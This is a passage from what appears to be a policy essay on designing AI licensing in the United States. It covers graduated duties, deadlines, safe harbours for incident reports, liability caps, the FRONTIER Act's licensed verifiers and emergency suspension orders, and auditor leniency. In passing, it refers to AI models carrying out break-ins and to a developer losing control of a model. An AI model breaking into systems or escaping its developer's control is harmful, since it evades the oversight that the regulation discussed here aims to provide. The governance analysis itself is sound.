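Business groups oppose restrictions on competition grounds. In December the Business Software Alliance urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, whose benefits include lower costs across many industries, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had already warned against broad restrictions. Many of them have a commercial interest because they sell or use such models, but duties on hosts could still entrench the largest hosts, since small ones would find screening hardest to afford. Exempting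 small hosts would let attackers use them to avoid screening. A government-funded screening system open to every host would avoid this trade-off, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

Free-speech objections are strongest against a ban on publishing or downloading model weights. A duty on hosts is easier to defend because it regulates a commercial service, but a host that fears liability will refuse more than the law requires. Hugging Face's staff met this kind of caution when commercial models refused to help them analyse an attack. A rule could reduce excessive refusals by protecting hosts from liability if they follow a published screening standard, even if an attacker occasionally gets through.

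The surveillance objection is harder to answer, and it is stronger against some checks than others. Identity checks on customers who rent 760 chips affect few companies, and cloud providers generally know customers of that size already. Screening requests is more intrusive, because people put medical questions and trade secrets into chatbots. A regulator could let hosts keep only the requests their systems flag, and require a court order before officials read them.

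A government could not learn from either measure what the insurer's server is doing. To find out, it would have to inspect private computers or require chips to report what they run. It would then be monitoring every business with a similar server to catch a few criminals. Some supporters of licensing may accept that for models that could help kill thousands of people. It would be hard to justify for a model like GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, because attackers could avoid the monitoring by moving their server abroad.

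## Making it cheaper to hold a licence than to avoid one

A company has no financial reason to comply with a licence if complying would cost $30 million and it expects to lose only $25 million in penalties without one. If holding the licence were worth $10 million to the company, the net cost of complying would fall to $20 million and the company would comply. A government can therefore bring some companies into a licensing system by making licences more valuable, without catching more violators or raising fines.

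This works only on companies that the authorities can partly reach. A foreign developer with no assets in the country expects to pay no penalty, so the licence would have to be worth more than the full $30 million to it. The benefit also goes to companies that would have complied anyway. If the government gives cash to five famous companies and one obscure one, it spends $60 million to change the behaviour of only the obscure one.

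A good licensing design reduces displacement, treats providers that pose equal risks equally, and does not weaken safety. The safety criterion is needed because abolishing the licence would also eliminate displacement.

### Duties that rise in steps

Suppose a licence costs nothing for training runs below 10²⁶ operations and $30 million for runs above that. A developer expects the last tenth of its planned run, which would cross the threshold, to earn it an extra $5 million. It will stop just short of the threshold. If the licence's duties were instead phased in at ten thresholds, each adding $3 million, stopping short of any one of them would save less than the extra training would earn. The developer would finish the run, and the largest developers would still pay the full $30 million.

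The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, but the duties still rise sharply from one to the next. Once the law has been in force for a year, a developer that reaches the middle tier must meet all of that tier's extra duties within 90 days.

Graduated duties treat equal risks equally only if the tiers are based on risk. FRONTIER's upper tiers are based on revenue and spending, so two developers with equally dangerous models could have quite different duties. The difference matters most in an emergency, because only the top tier's outside verifiers have to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophe. That tier contains about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Smaller developers must report serious incidents to the regulator, but the regulator has no duty to pass those reports on.

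Tiered requirements based on models' abilities would be fairer. Every developer above a low threshold could take a short set of standard tests, and only those whose models did well at hacking or weapons design would face a full review. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, so that no developer could avoid a full review by not looking for these abilities.

### Deadlines and published criteria

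A predictable delay should drive away fewer customers than an unpredictable one of the same average length. Suppose one authority always takes 30 days to decide. Another also averages 30 days, but takes 10 days for five models out of six and 130 days for the sixth. A customer that can wait 45 days for a new model will always stay with its licensed provider under the first authority, but will have to leave one time in six under the second. Because it can't tell in advance which model will be delayed, it may keep a Chinese model ready every time.

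According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI waited only 12 days, until 8 July, to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. But customers could not have known on the first day that the wait would be so short.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will let models through without checking them, but if it counts as refusal, the authority can block a model without giving a reason. The better rule probably depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so it could release the model after the deadline and withdraw it if the authority later objected. Open weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, so their release should wait for a decision.

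Published criteria let developers fix problems before applying for a licence, which shortens the wait. But developers may also train their models just to pass the tests. An authority can reduce that risk by publishing which abilities it tests and what counts as a failure, while keeping the questions secret. These measures don't require lower safety standards, though a deadline that officials can meet only by skipping tests would lower them in practice.

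### Safe harbours and the lesson from aviation

A safe harbour gives legal protection to a company that meets stated conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly. American aviation has had one for individuals since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. The FAA had tried to collect such reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

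*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends the aviation approach for AI and credits it with commercial flying's very low accident rate. That effect is hard to establish, because collision-warning systems, better engines and flight simulators arrived over the same decades. Denmark provides better evidence for the narrower claim that protecting people makes them report.

Danish air traffic controllers who admitted a mistake used to risk prosecution. A law that took effect in 2001 made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or drug and alcohol abuse. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Much of that increase came from minor events that nobody had previously recorded. But reports of aircraft flying too close together also rose,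 from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of these incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them. The figures don't show whether the law made flying safer.

FRONTIER also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, but it offers them no relief from penalties. Although it promises confidentiality, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets state attorneys general choose to receive the reports, and those who do can sue developers for violations. Pilots, by contrast, report to NASA because it can't punish them.

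Suppose a developer breaches its published safety framework for 60 days and loses control of a model as a result. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a prompt report exposes it to a fine of up to $60 million. If it stays silent and outsiders find out a year later, it faces the same $60 million plus up to $362 million for the late report. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected maximum fine is about $42 million, so silence is cheaper. Courts would rarely impose the maximum, but silence would still be cheaper if they reduced both penalties by the same proportion. A safe harbour that waived the $60 million for a prompt report would make reporting cheaper.

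A waiver should not cover deliberate breaches or stop victims from suing. It also needs investigators to check what developers report. FRONTIER requires a report to give little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the regulator would have no power to demand documents. A developer could then get the waiver by submitting a few vague sentences. Employees could report what they knew through the same channel, but the July bill dropped an earlier draft's protection against being fired for reporting.

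Safe harbours would do little to stop customers leaving licensed companies. Their main advantage is fairness, because companies would be penalised less for disclosing incidents, as Anthropic may have been after it disclosed its models' break-ins. Hosts and unlicensed developers could qualify on the same terms, and the regulator would then learn something about companies it otherwise cannot see.

### Limited liability and government contracts

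A government could also reward licensees by limiting what they pay if their models cause harm. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage, an expected cost of $50 million. Capping its liability at $4 billion would save it $10 million a year on average, the amount the company at the start of this section needed.

The usual objection is that such a cap makes developers less careful, and the same figures support it. A precaution that costs $45 million a year and removes the risk is worth buying when the developer expects to lose $50 million, but not when the cap reduces that expected loss to $40 million. If the licence requires the precaution, the cap does no harm. The danger is that developers will skip precautions that the regulator doesn't know to require, because they understand their own models better than any regulator does.

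The cap also rewards the wrong companies. A $4 billion cap is worth nothing to a company with $40 million in assets, and the large developers that benefit would mostly have complied anyway. Congress is also hardly moving toward limiting liability, since a House draft described by Law360 would make developers easier to sue. If legislators want to offer licensees an incentive, they could protect them from punitive damages without reducing victims' compensation.

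Government contracts are a safer reward, because a government can buy only from licensed developers without excusing them from any obligation. These contracts may also be growing in value. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes a 5 June presidential memorandum that speeds up the military's adoption of AI and makes suppliers more accountable. The law firm also expects the voluntary framework for frontier models to affect who gets access to federal cybersecurity tools, which would be useful to a company of any size.

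Opponents will object, largely correctly, that contracts entrench the companies that already know how to win them. A start-up without a sales office in Washington may gain nothing, while licensed rivals will gain a large customer. The government could instead pay for small developers' safety tests. Giving 20 developers $10 million each would cost $200 million a year, but the money would go to companies that might otherwise avoid the licence, and it would buy more testing.

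Even that might not be enough. The calculation at the start assumes that a company must either comply or break the law, but it can also close. If a company has $60 million in revenue, the remaining $20 million is still a third of its revenue. Steps that start low would protect such companies better than a benefit added to a heavy licence.

### Rules that bind every provider

A government that licenses only some providers can still set a few rules for all of them. It could forbid them to help a customer they know is planning an attack, or to lie about a model's test results. FRONTIER forbids false statements in the reports that developers must publish with new models, but only for developers above its computation threshold, so a small company could report a safety test it never ran without breaking that rule.

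Rules that apply to all providers, licensed or not, narrow the gap by raising unlicensed providers' costs. If the rules cost every provider $5 million, and a licensed company's $30 million already includes that amount, its disadvantage falls from $30 million to $25 million. The effect is modest because rules that suit a hobbyist as well as Google have to be simple and cheap to follow. The rules would still apply to hosts, specialists that adapt other companies' models, and foreign services with local customers.

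They would also treat equal risks most equally, since a provider's duties would depend on what it did. The Office of Sen. Blumenthal set out a related plan in 2023 to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Under that plan, a small company could need a licence because of what its product was for.

Criminals would ignore these rules. The June 2026 executive order deals with them more directly, by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting hackers who use AI. If the police can find a hacker, prosecutors can bring charges as readily over the use of a downloaded Chinese model as over the use of ChatGPT.

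### Licensing the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER would give licences to the organisations that check developers, known as independent verification organisations, and not to the developers themselves. Two House committees received the bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan's later revision keeps the verifiers. Under the July text, the system would work as follows:

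1. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, has 180 days to write rules for verifiers.
2. An organisation applies with a plan for its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
3. Each developer in the top tier hires a verifier within a year of the first one with spare capacity getting its licence.
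4. The verifier examines the developer's safety work, including its internal use of models, and reports at least every six months. The regulator and the developer receive the report at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the fixes are adequate. The regulator gets that opinion within 30 days of the original report.
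6. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report it within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

A verifier that disapproves of a model can't stop its release, but it can trigger the power that does.

Verifiers apply a loose standard, under which a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Read literally, this would allow a model with $2 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. The regulator could set stricter minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but the bill does not oblige it to.

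### Emergency orders

The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order can take effect immediately. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.

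A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so deliberately can go to prison for up to ten years.

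Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot consider a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A federal court in Washington then hears the case quickly, but it can overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted nearly 19 days, so under FRONTIER it could have begun and ended without a judge looking at the evidence. Anthropic would at least have been told the reasons for the order and what it had to do to get it lifted.

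FRONTIER would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the improvised controls of summer 2026, though officials could try to avoid the limit by citing a different reason. A rival bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both, FRONTIER would override the department's shutdown power unless the rival bill expressly referred to FRONTIER.

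The orders have a limited effect outside the licensed companies. They cover altered copies of a suspended model and, unless the Secretary says otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights is probably free to keep using them. The power does not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous they are.

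### Checking developers or approving each release

Supporters of approval before release think that checking afterwards is too late. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical but that the abilities that could cause it already exist, especially in hacking. The memo, published by the think tank Third Way, points out that the United States already vets other products that affect health and safety before they go on sale. Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply the same principle, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

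Requiring approval before release causes more displacement, because every new model has to wait while unlicensed competitors release theirs. FRONTIER avoids that routine delay. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, since an emergency order can withdraw the model if the verifier finds something alarming.

Replacing approval before release with continuing checks works poorly for open weights, because no emergency order can recall them. A developer could publish them the day after a verifier's report, and the next scheduled report might be six months away. FRONTIER requires the developer to publish its own risk assessment by the time of release, but no outsider has to agree with it. A law could require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and continuing checks for everything else. That would limit the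 delay to the releases where it does the most good, but it would also put American open-weight developers further behind Chinese ones.

Either design needs competent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that neither certified assessors nor many of the necessary tests exist yet, and that creating them will take years. In a shortage, FRONTIER's duty to hire a verifier would never begin, leaving the largest developers unchecked, while a strict approval system would stop their releases.

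### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

FRONTIER's verifiers would have about five customers. A verifier that lost one of them for being too strict might lose a fifth of its market, so it would have a strong reason to be lenient. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, nonetheless praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Some in the industry worried instead that auditing under the June draft would be too strict, and one critic complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

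The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

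FRONTIER has some protection against the same problem. The regulator must withdraw a verifier's licence if the models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer failed to act. The regulator can also order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, much as officials in Gujarat rechecked readings.

Other provisions have the opposite effect. Developers choose their verifiers. The bill forbids them to make an auditor's fee for the annual compliance audit depend on the result, but this ban doesn't cover the verifier's assessment, which the bill leaves to future rules. Victims of a catastrophe can sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a city that lost its power supply could claim nothing from the verifier for the damage, even if the verifier had been dishonest.

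Verifiers may need some immunity, because no small organisation could insure itself against a $10 billion disaster and few would enter the business without protection. But Congress could make honest verification more likely at little cost by adopting the Gujarat arrangement, in which the regulator would assign verifiers at random and pay them from a charge on developers. With so few verifiers, random assignment would be less effective than it was in India, but a developer could no longer dismiss a verifier for reporting bad news.

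| Design | Lowers displacement? | Treats equal risks equally? | Weakens safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise in steps | Yes, for developers near a threshold | Only if the steps follow ability instead of size | Yes, if a dangerous model falls in a low tier |
| Deadlines and published criteria | Yes, because customers can plan | Yes, among licensees | Only if officials skip tests or silence allows an open-weight release |
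| Safe harbour for prompt reports | Very little | Yes, by reducing the penalty for openness | Not if it excludes deliberate breaches |
| Capped liability | Very little, since small companies gain nothing | No, it favours large companies | Yes, for precautions the licence does not require |
| Government contracts | Somewhat, among companies that can win them | No, it favours established suppliers | No |
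| Basic rules for every provider | Somewhat, among hosts and other open businesses | Yes | No |
| Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Yes, compared with approval | Partly, since verifiers check only about five companies | Yes, compared with approval, for open-weight releases |
| Approval before each release | No, it adds a delay | Only among developers above the threshold | No, if the tests are good |
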